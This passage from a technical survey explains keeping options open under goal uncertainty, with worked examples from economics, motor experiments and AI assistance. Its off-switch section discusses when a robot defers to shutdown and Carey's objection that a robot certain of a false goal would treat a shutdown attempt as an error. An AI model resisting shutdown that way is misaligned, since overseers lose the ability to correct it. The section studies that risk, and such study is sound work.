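The available positions must also differ in which later choices they leave open, as the hub and goal 1 do. A firm that builds a factory now can no longer choose whether to own one next year, as it could if it waited.

Finally, flexibility must be worth more than it costs. In another of Siddiqui's examples, a power company needs an extra 100 megawatts of capacity this year and another 100 next year. A coal plant big enough for both costs 180 million dollars to build and 19 million a year to run for each 100 megawatts. An oil plant half that size costs 100 million to build and 20 million a year to run. At 10% interest, the total cost is 579 million for the coal plant and 611 million for two oil plants. Now suppose that next year the annual cost of running an oil plant will change to either 30 million or 10 million. The company can build one oil plant now and decide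 next year whether its second plant should burn oil or coal. This lowers the expected cost to 555 million, which makes the small plant the cheaper way to start. If the first oil plant cost 125 million, the coal plant would again be cheaper, even though starting with oil would still let the company choose its second plant later.

### Letting the agent leave a wrong goal

On the original map, an agent that enters the wrong goal can never leave it. Suppose instead that it can return from any goal to the start in one move, and everything else stays the same. The run still ends when the agent reaches its true goal, and the agent still learns which goal that is right after its first move.

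If the agent goes directly to goal 1 and that is its goal, it collects 0.90 as before. If its goal is goal 2 or goal 3, it must go back to the start, then to the hub, then to the right goal. It arrives after four moves instead of never, which is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. With equal priors, the direct move is now worth

0.90/3 + 2 × 0.656/3 = 0.74,

up from 0.30. The hub is still worth 0.81, so it remains the better first move, but its advantage has shrunk from 0.51 to 0.07.

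The agent also needs less confidence to justify a guess when it can come back from a wrong one. If p is the probability of goal 1, going straight to goal 1 is better than going to the hub when 0.90p + 0.656(1 − p) > 0.81, which means p must be above about 0.63. On the original map, where a wrong guess is permanent, p had to be above 0.90. An agent that thinks goal 1 is 75% likely should therefore go straight there if it can come back, and to the hub if it can't.

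Different ways out of a wrong goal give different answers.

| Where the agent can go from a wrong goal | Moves to the right goal after a wrong guess | Value of the direct move, equal priors | Probability of goal 1 above which to go directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Never arrives | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The start | 4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The hub | 3 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Any other goal | 2 | 0.84 | 0 |

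In the last row, the agent reaches the right goal in one move if it guesses correctly. If it guesses wrong, it still gets there in two, which is as fast as going through the hub. It should therefore try goal 1 first if there is any chance that goal 1 is right.

Patience raises the confidence an agent needs before guessing, but by less on the map where it can return to the start. If wrong guesses are permanent, the agent needs a probability above γ to justify a guess, so with γ at 0.99 it must be more than 99% sure of goal 1. If it can return, it needs to be only 66% sure with γ at 0.99, up from 63% with γ at 0.9. A patient agent loses little by going slowly to the hub, but it also loses little by making a mistake it can correct. So an agent that expects to learn its goal late, discounts little and can undo most moves should often act on its best guess.

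### When better information leads to less flexible choices

One would expect an agent to choose more flexibly now if it will learn more later. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) investigates when this is true by comparing decision makers who start out equally uncertain and differ only in how much they will learn before their next decision. One source of information counts as better than another if everyone would do at least as well with it, whatever decision they face.

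Epstein proves that the expectation is right for an all-or-nothing commitment. A totally irreversible choice settles everything that follows, so later information can't change its value. Better information either raises the value of staying flexible or leaves it the same, so a decision maker who would stay flexible with poor information will also do so with good information. In the original map, for example, the direct move is worth 0.30 with or without disclosure.

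The same holds in some cases where the decision maker can choose how much to commit. Epstein describes a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland this year and more later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner will learn about how useful farms and highways will be, the less land they should pave now.

Saving money is different because the prospect of learning more gives reasons both for and against keeping options open. In Epstein's model, a person divides a fixed amount of wealth between three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, while savings from the second earn an uncertain one, and the person may get news about the uncertain return before deciding how much to save in the second period. Saving keeps options open, whereas spending is irreversible. More informative news makes first-period savings more useful, because the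 person can divide them more sensibly between the remaining periods, and this is a reason to save more. But it also makes the person better off later for any given amount saved, so there is less need to go without today.

The balance depends on how quickly the value of extra spending falls as a person spends more. Epstein represents this by α, the person's *relative risk aversion*. If spending doubles, the value of one more unit falls by half when α is 1 and by three quarters when α is 2. Better information increases first-period saving when α is below 1, reduces it when α is above 1 and has no effect when α is 1.

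To see how large the effects can be, suppose first-period savings earn no interest, the person doesn't discount the future, and second-period savings either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. Epstein's formulas then give these shares of wealth saved in the first period.

| α | With no news about the return | With full news before the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
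| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The changes are small even though the uncertainty is extreme, but they do go in opposite directions.

A larger early commitment can give a firm more room to respond to later news. In Epstein's model, a firm orders machines, then gets news about the price of its product, and then hires workers. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the prospect of more informative news leads the firm to order fewer machines and adjust its workforce later. But if workers need machines to be productive, that prospect can lead it to order more, because a firm with few machines gains little from hiring when the price turns out to be high.

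*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the usual effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are reluctant to vary their consumption over time. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar limit in a model of a product that may turn out to be harmful. Expected scientific progress justifies cutting consumption earlier only if people's *prudence*, which measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For savers of the kind Epstein describes, this condition also reduces to α < 1.

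Choosing between two doors resembles the all-or-nothing case, so late disclosure favours the flexible choice. A robot that must decide how much of its battery to use before it learns its goal is more like the saver. To decide whether to conserve more charge, it needs to know both that an announcement is coming and how quickly extra charge becomes less useful.

### Option value when the goal is certain

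The factory's owner knows the goal is to make money and is uncertain only about the price of widgets. Uncertainty about other facts can also make it better to wait. Siddiqui fixes the price at 200 and lets the building cost change from 1,600 to either 2,400 or 800. Building now is still worth 600, and waiting to see whether the cost falls is worth 636. In another variant, the price stays at 200 and the cost at 2,000, but the interest rate moves from 10% to either 15% or 5%. Building now is worth 806 and waiting is worth 1,000. If the interest rate were sure to stay at 10%, building now would be worth 200 and building next year only 182, so waiting is better only because the rate is uncertain.

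An agent can also be certain of its destination but unsure how to reach it. Suppose a flood has washed out one of the two bridges on the way, with each equally likely to be open, and the agent will learn after its first move which one is still standing. It can commit to the nearer bridge and arrive after two moves if that bridge is open, or go to a fork from which it can take either bridge and arrive after three. With γ at 0.9, committing is worth 0.405 and going to the fork is worth 0.729. The agent should therefore keep both bridges within reach, even though it has only one goal.

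Uncertainty about the world can produce exactly the same values on the three-goal map as uncertainty about the goal. A courier might always have the same errand, to fetch a parcel that is equally likely to be at any of the map's three goals, and learn where it is after the first move. Going to the hub is then worth 0.81 and going directly to the first goal 0.30, as they are for an agent that doesn't know its goal. All the other values match too, so the courier and the agent should behave identically, and we couldn't tell them apart by their movements on this map. We could distinguish them by telling both at the outset where the parcel was. The courier would go straight there, while the agent would still be waiting to learn its goal.

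Goal uncertainty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have reason to keep its options open. The courier has such a reason even though it is certain of its goal. An uncertain agent has no such reason if it can move freely between goals, or if nobody will ever tell it which goal it has. Whether the uncertainty is about goals or about something else also matters little to the mathematics. Epstein uses the same theorem to analyse the planner with the farmland, who is unsure how much farms and highways will be worth to people, and the firm, which is unsure of a market price.

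### Menus and future tastes

Observers often want to reason in the other direction and infer uncertainty from a liking for options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how far this inference can go. He studied choices between *menus*, sets of options from which a person will later pick one. A person with a preference for flexibility considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.

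Someone who is sure of their tastes prefers larger menus only weakly, meaning that they consider a menu at least as good after options are added. If they know they want steak, a menu is worth as much to them as its best item, so adding fish to a menu with steak makes it neither better nor worse. Combining two menus therefore can't produce anything better than the better of the two. The value of the best item can't explain why someone would rather have both steak and fish on the menu than either alone.

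Kreps's theorem covers people who make such choices, provided their ranking of menus is consistent and meets one further condition. If adding fish to a menu makes no difference, then it must still make no difference after the restaurant adds other dishes. This condition rules out options that are worthless on a short menu and become valuable on a longer one. Kreps proved that any such ranking over a finite set of options has the form

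V(A) = the sum, over possible future tastes s, of the highest U(a, s) among the items a on menu A.

U(a, s) is the value of item a to a person whose taste turns out to be s. The person therefore behaves as if they don't yet know their tastes, but will learn them before ordering and then pick the best item available.

When disclosure comes late, the value of each position on the three-goal map has the same form. An agent at the hub has a menu of three goals. With equal priors, each goal adds 0.30 to the menu's value, for a total of 0.90. The menu would be worth 0.60 if the hub led only to goals 1 and 2, and 0.30 if it led only to goal 1. An agent that knows it has goal 1 would value all three menus at 0.90, because each includes goal 1.

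The theorem shows only that people who like larger menus choose as if they were uncertain about their tastes. They may not actually be uncertain. The courier with the hidden parcel ranks menus in the same way, but in that case s would stand for the parcel's location. Someone who simply enjoys having a choice might also rank them this way. Even if s does stand for tastes, we can't infer the person's probabilities from the ranking, because a taste with a probability of 1/3 and a value of 1 contributes as much to the sum as one with a probability of 2/3 and a value of 1/2.

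Almost any consistent preference for larger menus can be interpreted as uncertainty about future tastes. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, relaxed Kreps's further condition and assumed only that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. They found that the person can still be described as uncertain about future tastes, but as extremely pessimistic about them instead of averaging over them. An observer who interprets every preference for flexibility as goal uncertainty will therefore seldom find a counterexample.

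A preference for smaller menus falls outside Kreps's theorem. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to give him a desire he didn't want to act on. The person in Kreps's formula counts every future taste as worth satisfying. Similarly, an agent that waits at the hub treats the goal it will learn as its real goal. An agent that expected to be told a false goal, or to acquire one it now rejects, might have reason to commit itself before the announcement.

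### How people choose before they know the goal

*Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports an experiment in which participants chose a portfolio and later an investment. When they expected more information before choosing the investment, they kept their portfolio more flexible, as Henry's result predicts.

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, studied the same problem in movements that last less than a second. Participants saw two possible targets 20 centimetres away and had to start reaching before they knew which was correct. The correct one lit up once the hand had moved four centimetres. Participants could aim at one target and hope it was the right one, or reach between the two and change course later. They could not pause until they knew, because the trial ended if they slowed down too much.

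One theory holds that people reach between the targets because the brain prepares a movement to each and unintentionally blends them. Another holds that they do it to keep both targets within range. To separate these theories, Wong and Haith had sixteen participants make slow reaches, which took about 0.6 seconds, and fast ones, which took about 0.3. Fast reaches leave very little time to use information about the target, so if the second theory is right, people should reach between the targets mainly when they are moving slowly.

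| Hand speed when the target lit up | Success of in-between reaches | Success of direct reaches | Share of reaches that went in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 metres per second | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.40–0.50 metres per second | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

Participants mostly reached between the targets when that was the more successful approach and mostly picked one when it wasn't. They also reached in between somewhat less often when the targets were further apart, where an in-between reach leaves the hand further from either one. In a second experiment, ten participants had to start moving within 0.4 seconds of seeing the targets, and the pattern was the same. At slower speeds, in-between reaches succeeded 55% of the time and direct ones 27%. At faster speeds, in-between reaches succeeded 27% of the time and direct ones 40%.

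Participants chose their own reaches, so other differences between those reaches may contribute to the gap in success rates. Participants also varied a good deal, and three of the sixteen in the first experiment never reached between the targets, even when it would probably have helped.

*Motor planning under uncertainty* (Alhussein and Smith, 2021) raises a different objection. When a task rewards going directly to one target, participants may consciously pick a target before they move, so their movements would reveal little about how the brain plans an uncertain movement. The paper's experiment avoided this problem. Sixteen participants learned to push back against a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways, in one direction on reaches to the left or right target and in the opposite direction on reaches to the centre. They then faced a left and a right target without knowing which was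 correct, and reached between them. If they had blended the two side movements, they would have pushed as they did on reaches to the side targets. Their force was much closer to the one suited to a central reach, which suggests that they had planned the in-between movement as a separate movement.

People sometimes give up flexibility that would help them. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which participants steered a figure across a two-dimensional map to either of two equally good restaurants. They were told to finish in as few steps as possible, and the instructions did not mention commitment. Participants had nothing to learn about their goal, since either restaurant would do, but unexpected drift could push the figure off its route and make the other restaurant the better choice. The games were designed so that committing early could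 make performance worse.

Participants committed anyway. After drift, they tended to persist with the restaurant they had been heading for, even when the other had become the better choice. They preferred paths that led to only one restaurant over paths that could lead to either. They also committed to distant destinations before reaching nearer ones. An agent computed to maximise expected reward did none of this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment may save mental effort and make a person's actions easier for others to predict. Neither benefit is included in the game's score or in the calculations on the three-goal map, where thinking takes no effort and nobody else is watching. For a person with limited attention, keeping two plans open may be harder than it is on the map.

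People also err in the opposite direction. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping doors open*, ran four experiments with computer games in which players clicked on doors to enter rooms. In one version, all three rooms stayed available. In another, each click shrank the doors of the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their original width, so a room disappeared if the player stayed away for 15 clicks. Players who faced shrinking doors spent more effort and money to keep rooms available, even rooms that seemed of little interest to them, and this cost them more than the rooms could have earned.

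Under real-options theory, players should have let most of those doors close, because they could expect to lose more than they gained by keeping them open. Shin reports in *Three essays in marketing* that the last experiment points to a form of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, rather than a strong desire for flexibility, as the reason they didn't. A player who was keeping a room available in case it proved useful would stop once it was clear that the room was poor, while one who disliked seeing doors disappear would keep clicking.

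## When the goal has to be inferred

An agent can learn its goal without anyone announcing it. A helper who sees a cook take out flour and sugar can conclude that dinner is probably not a curry. Such evidence arrives gradually and can mislead, and how much the agent gets may depend on where it goes. A full announcement, as in the delayed specification game, is the special case in which a single, perfectly reliable piece of evidence arrives whatever the agent does.

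### Acting on a belief

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call this problem a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. A person has one goal from a finite list, such as the dishes they might cook, and keeps it for the whole task. The person and a computer assistant take turns acting, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. It tries to maximise the person's total reward.

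The assistant holds a *belief* b, which gives each goal a probability and starts out equal to the goal prior. Each time the person acts, the assistant applies Bayes' rule:

new b(g) = b(g) × P(action | state, g) / Z.

The middle term is the probability that a person with goal g would take that action in that state, and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose stew, cake and salad are equally likely, and the cook starts by fetching flour 10% of the time when making a stew, 80% when making a cake and never when making a salad. If the cook fetches flour, the probabilities become 1/9, 8/9 and 0.

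This calculation needs a model of the person. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that people usually choose actions close to the best ones for their goal, then adjust the model as they watch a particular user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what the agent learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and the next block can usually go either to the side or on top. When the person puts the block on top, the robot learns the goal if they would do so for only one of the shapes, but learns nothing if they would do so for both.

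The agent's prospects now depend on its belief as well as its position, so V(s, b) replaces V(s, g). On the original three-goal map, where the agent can't leave a goal, two rules determine it:

- entering goal g is worth b(g), the probability that g is the right goal
- in any other state s, V(s, b) = γ × the highest expected value of V(s′, b′) that some action can secure, where b′ is the belief after whatever the agent observes in s′.

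Evidence helps because the agent can act differently after different observations. It doesn't make any goal more likely on average, because the agent's possible later beliefs average to its current belief. If no more evidence will come, the hub is worth 0.9 times the probability of the most likely goal.

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a hidden goal is *PSPACE-complete*, even when the effect of every action is certain. Computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. The proof relies on cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help. People pursuing a goal usually reveal it much sooner, so simpler methods may work.

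### A signal at the hub

Suppose the agent receives one signal when it reaches the hub. The signal indicates the true goal with probability q and is otherwise equally likely to indicate either of the other two. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, the indicated goal is the true one with probability q. Reaching it through the hub takes two moves, so this plan is worth 0.81q. Moving directly to goal 1 is still worth 0.30, so the hub is the better first move when q exceeds about 0.37.

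A random guess at the goal would be right a third of the time. The agent should go to the hub even for a signal barely more accurate than that, because the detour itself lowers its reward by only 0.03.

A signal that is usually wrong can also be useful. If q is 0, the agent can rule out the named goal and choose between the other two, which is worth 0.405. The hub therefore also beats the direct move when q is below about 0.26.

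The signal has to be more accurate if the agent already favours goal 1. Let p be the probability of goal 1, with the rest split equally between the other two. The agent should ignore a signal for another goal unless q is greater than p, and a signal that can't change its choice is worthless. If q is greater than p, following the signal picks the right goal with probability q, so the agent should go to the hub when 0.81q > 0.90p, which means q > p/0.9. An agent that is 60% sure of goal 1 needs a signal that is right more than two thirds of the time. With a perfect signal, this rule gives the same 90% threshold as full disclosure.

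If the agent can collect more signals by waiting, it has to decide when to stop. Suppose each further step at the hub brings an independent signal that is right 60% of the time. An agent that acts on the first signal succeeds 60% of the time, and so does one that always waits for exactly two, because the second signal either confirms the first or leaves the two named goals tied. An agent that plans only one signal ahead therefore sees no reason to wait for a second. But if the first two signals conflict, a third can break the tie. The best plan is to commit after two matching signals and keep waiting after two conflicting ones, which raises the value from 0.486 to about 0.504. Two matching signals make the agent only 82% sure, but waiting for near-certainty would be a mistake.

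### When the evidence lies away from the hub

The signal at the hub lets the agent collect evidence while keeping its options open. Suppose instead that the hub has no signal, but the agent can look up its goal at an archive one move from the start. The only way out of the archive leads back to the start. An agent that goes to the archive first reaches goal 1 after three moves, or goal 2 or 3 after four, which is worth 0.68 on average. The direct move is worth 0.30 and the hub 0.27. The agent should therefore go to the archive, even though every goal is further from there than from the start. The hub would be the better first move only if it also had a signal that was right more than 84% of the time.

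Gathering evidence about the goal can be worthwhile even when it permanently removes options. Suppose the archive's exits lead only to goals 1 and 2, so an agent that enters can never reach goal 3. The agent still learns its goal there and succeeds two times in three, after two moves. This is worth 0.54, nearly twice the value of any plan without evidence. An agent that wanted to keep as many goals as possible within reach would go to the hub instead, where it would have to guess among all three goals and would succeed less often.

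When an agent has to find out its goal, uncertainty can be a reason to leave the best-connected place on the map, because it may learn more elsewhere. This conflict between learning the goal and keeping options open can't arise in the delayed specification game, where nothing the agent does affects what it learns.

Asking a question often takes fewer steps than other ways of getting evidence. If the agent can use one step at the hub to ask what its goal is, it reaches the goal in three steps, and the plan is worth 0.729. The agent should go to the hub and ask unless it is more than 81% sure of goal 1. Fern and colleagues left questions out of their experiments, but they expected that an assistant would need to look only a few steps ahead to use them well.

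### Trying goals in turn

An agent that can survive a wrong guess can also find its goal by trying the candidates until one works. On the map where the agent can return from a wrong goal to the start, it can try goals 1, 2 and 3 in order and reach the right one after one, four or seven moves. With equal priors, this is worth 0.68, about the same as a trip to the archive with the return path. The agent needs no signal or announcement, because each failure rules out a goal.

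Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, analyse a version of this problem in which the best policy is to search at random. In their model, an agent repeatedly attempts a task with a hidden goal and tries to minimise the expected number of attempts. Each attempt starts afresh, and the agent follows the same policy every time. For example, if a cookie is in one of two jars, an agent that always looks in the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one.

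If the policy reaches goal g with probability π(g), an agent with that goal needs 1/π(g) attempts on average. Averaging over the prior p(g) gives

expected attempts = the sum over goals of p(g) / π(g).

When the average number of attempts is at its minimum, moving a little of the probability of trying one goal to another makes no difference. Trying goal g slightly less often raises the average in proportion to p(g) / π(g)², so this ratio must be the same for every goal. π(g) is therefore proportional to the square root of p(g). An agent that thinks one goal has a probability of 8/9 and two others 1/18 each should try the likely goal two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. It then needs two attempts on average.

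If the agent chose each goal in proportion to its probability, it would need three attempts on average, the same as if it chose all three equally often. It would need fewer attempts when the likely goal was the right one, but enough extra attempts when a rare goal was right to cancel the benefit.

A central position has no value in this search because nothing the agent learns during an attempt can redirect that attempt. Each attempt either reaches the right goal or fails, so an agent that waited at the hub every time would never finish.

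Eysenbach and Levine show that an existing family of methods, *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, can produce this policy. These methods add a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the reward is half the logarithm of p(g), their solution has exactly the square-root form, provided that some policy can reach the goals in those proportions. In ten randomly generated problems with five options each, the method converged to the policy with the fewest expected attempts.

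The agent has to randomise because it doesn't remember its failures. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), which applies the result to a related problem, calls the solution the optimal *memoryless* policy. An agent with a memory would try the goals from most to least likely and never repeat one. In the example, this takes 1.17 attempts on average instead of two. Eysenbach and Levine also give the example of a physician who changes the prescription until the patient recovers. A physician who remembers which drugs failed doesn't need to prescribe at random, unless a drug that failed once might work the next time.

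### The QMDP shortcut

Because exact solutions are so hard to compute, designers often use a shortcut called *QMDP*, or *hindsight optimisation*. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, who use it to control a robot arm, credit it to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). For each goal g, the designer calculates Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for g. The agent averages these values using its current belief,

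Q(s, a) = the sum over goals of b(g) × Q_g(s, a),

and takes the action with the highest average.

This calculation is exact if the agent learns its goal immediately after the action. Otherwise it is too optimistic, because no evidence could help more than learning the goal at the next step. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) notes that the method therefore underestimates the cost of reaching the goal. An agent that uses it also never tries to gather information, because it always expects to know the goal one step later.

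On the three-goal map, this mistake can leave the agent waiting forever. Suppose that the goals are equally likely and that nobody will ever reveal the right one. Under the shortcut, going from the hub to any one goal scores 0.90 / 3 = 0.30, while staying scores 0.81, the value of waiting one step and then going to the right goal. The agent therefore stays. The scores are the same at every later step, so it never leaves and earns nothing, although a guess from the hub would have been worth 0.30.

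The agent won't leave the hub until it is more than 90% sure of a goal, so if it gets only one signal, and that signal is right 60% of the time, it waits forever. If it gets a new signal at every step, it does eventually leave, but this plan is worth only about 0.40 from the start, less than the 0.486 it would get by acting on the first signal. If the map has an archive, the agent still goes to the hub and waits for an answer it could have found in the archive.

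Looking further ahead can correct the error. An agent that assumed it would learn the answer only after ten steps at the hub would see that guessing was better. But computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Fern and colleagues looked up to three steps ahead. In their simulations of one game, this increased the share of work that the assistant saved from 54% to 62%, and the computing time from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds per action.

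Javdani and colleagues argue that the shortcut suits their robot arm because its user constantly supplies evidence. The user steers the arm towards an object with two joysticks, and each push changes the robot's belief about which object they want. The robot doesn't need to look for information, and moving against the user's wishes to find out more would probably be annoying. The robot can also help before it knows the goal. If all the likely objects are ahead, moving forward brings the hand closer to each of them. The exception is when the hand is directly between two equally likely objects, where no movement helps with both.

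The robot updates its belief using only the user's joystick input, not the arm's movement. If it counted the arm's movement as evidence, it would move towards the object it thought the user most likely wanted, take that movement as a sign that the user wanted it, and become more and more confident in its own guess.

Ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, both with the shortcut and with a conventional system that guesses the most likely object and gives more help as the hand gets close to it. They finished faster with the shortcut and moved the joysticks less. Yet they leaned towards the conventional system, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant strongly preferring it and 4 meant no preference. This preference was not statistically significant in such a small group, but it went against what the researchers had expected.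 One user disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. A robot that helps with several goals at once makes movements that the user didn't ask for, and the calculation leaves out much of the downside for the user.

Averaging over goals can also keep goals within reach that a more committed assistant would give up. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares QMDP, which averages in this way, with an assistant that picks one goal at random, with probabilities given by its belief, and acts as if that goal were certain. In a game about doors, keys and gems, the best plan for the most likely goal sometimes puts another goal out of reach. QMDP kept both likely goals reachable, whereas the other assistant could make one unreachable. In one problem where the assistant's inferences about the goal were wrong, QMDP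 failed, while the random assistant sometimes helped because it occasionally picked a goal to which it had given too little probability.

### Assistants that learn the goal as they help

In a simple example from Shah and colleagues (2020), a robot assistant has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the person wants. It makes the dough first, because every pie needs dough, and asks about the filling only when it needs to know. Making the dough is on the shortest route to every goal, so the robot gives up nothing by keeping its options open. It would show option-preserving behaviour in the strict sense only if it held off on the most likely filling to wait for an answer.

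Fern and colleagues tested assistants in a different kitchen game, in which twelve graduate students each prepared dishes from a set of eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but the researchers did not let it pour them into the bowl, because pouring could not be undone. This made it much safer for the assistant to act on a guess. A version that tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others saved users 54% of their actions, while a version that acted more readily saved 64%. When the assistant can undo most mistakes, waiting for certainty helps little, as on the map where the agent can return from a wrong goal.

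In another of their games, a person crosses a grid to fetch an object and the assistant opens doors. Opening the wrong door is no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant always opens one. Two versions of the assistant saved users 55% and 51% of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%.

When help can't do harm, Fern and colleagues can bound the number of mistakes an assistant makes. In this simpler model, the assistant offers help with one action at a time, and the person accepts whenever the action suits their goal. The assistant offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each time the person declines, the total weight of the goals still possible falls by at least half. The true goal always remains, so if its prior probability is p(g),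 the assistant makes at most log₂(1/p(g)) mistakes. Averaged over goals, this bound is the *entropy* of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The average bound is about 1.6 mistakes with three equally likely goals and about ten with a thousand.

The bound doesn't apply to the original three-goal map, where a single wrong offer could be final. An assistant that led a person into goal 1 would learn from the person's disappointment that it had guessed wrong, but it couldn't correct the mistake.

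### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of reasoning to analyze when a robot should let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, they allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. Deferring is then worth U in the first case and 0 in the second. On average, this is never less than the robot can get by deciding for itself, and it is more if U could be either positive or negative.

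Suppose that U has a 60% chance of being 10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, while deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This is better than acting as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted immediately. If the robot were 99% sure the action was good, it should defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time.

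The person's decision plays the same role here as the signal at the hub, and the robot should wait for it only if it is more reliable than the robot's own guess. This kind of deference therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident.

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this makes the off switch depend on the designers having got everything else right. If they make a mistake in the robot's prior or its list of possible reward functions, the robot may become certain of a false goal, and would then interpret a person's attempt to switch it off as an error. But people would most need the switch to work when the designers have made a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, carefully checked component works correctly.

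One reply is that the robot should have a prior broad enough to include whatever the person might want, so that evidence, including the attempt to switch it off, could always correct its belief. This works if the prior gives the true goal too low a probability, though the correction may come late. It doesn't help if the robot has the wrong model of how people's actions relate to their goals, because more evidence may then make it more confident in the wrong answer. The game shows why an uncertain robot should accept correction, but a designer can't rely on the robot being uncertain whenever it is wrong.

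### Widening a person's options instead

An assistant can avoid inferring the goal by helping the person keep their own options open. Du and colleagues (2020) proposed helping people by increasing their empowerment, the influence their actions have on what happens next. Computing empowerment is hard, so their method simulates random behaviour by the person and measures how widely the final states vary. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to estimate how much the person's current action affects which states come later, and rewarded the assistant for increasing this influence.

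Myers and colleagues first tested their method on a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, it ended up performing about as well as the earlier method of Du and colleagues, which learned faster. With more blocks, it scored much higher, and the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The second test was the cooking game Overcooked, again with a simulated person. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

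| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens. The method that inferred the person's reward did no better than a random assistant in two of them, so the results are stronger evidence against that implementation than against goal inference in general. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

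Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, high empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The average is over goals spread evenly across all possible outcomes. People's goals are not spread evenly, however, so an assistant can increase a person's options while making it harder for them to get the one thing they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who choose to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not hinder them.

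Suppose the assistant chooses the first move on the three-goal map and the person, who knows the goal, chooses the rest. The values are the same as when an agent learns its goal after its first move, so the hub is the right choice unless the assistant is more than 90% sure of goal 1. The assistant can go there without a model of the person. But an assistant that always widens options would go to the hub even after the person had asked for goal 1, and the person would lose a tenth of the reward.

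Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also design a robot that forms no beliefs about what people want. To measure a person's power, they take the probability of achieving each goal the person might have, raise it to the power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. When ζ is above 1, reliable options count for more. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 0. The robot therefore has a reason to reduce people's uncertainty as well as to add to their choices.

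The robot also has a reason to make and keep commitments, such as always responding to a given command in the same way. This lets a person direct it towards whatever goal they have at the time, and the robot can follow the instruction without having predicted it.

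## How far keeping goals reachable resembles maximising empowerment

Du et al. and Myers et al. used empowerment to let an assistant help a person without knowing the person's goal. An agent that doesn't know its own goal could use empowerment too, by moving to wherever its empowerment is highest and waiting there for instructions. On the three-goal map, this rule can produce the right first move, but it can also keep the agent at the start when it should go to the hub.

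### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel from the agent to itself. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it by observing the state in which it ends up. The definition of n-step empowerment is

empowerment(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A at random,

where A is the sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after the last of them, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that the end state reveals on average about the sequence. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and doesn't react to what happens on the way. It also never has to behave in the way that achieves the maximum, because empowerment measures only what it could do.

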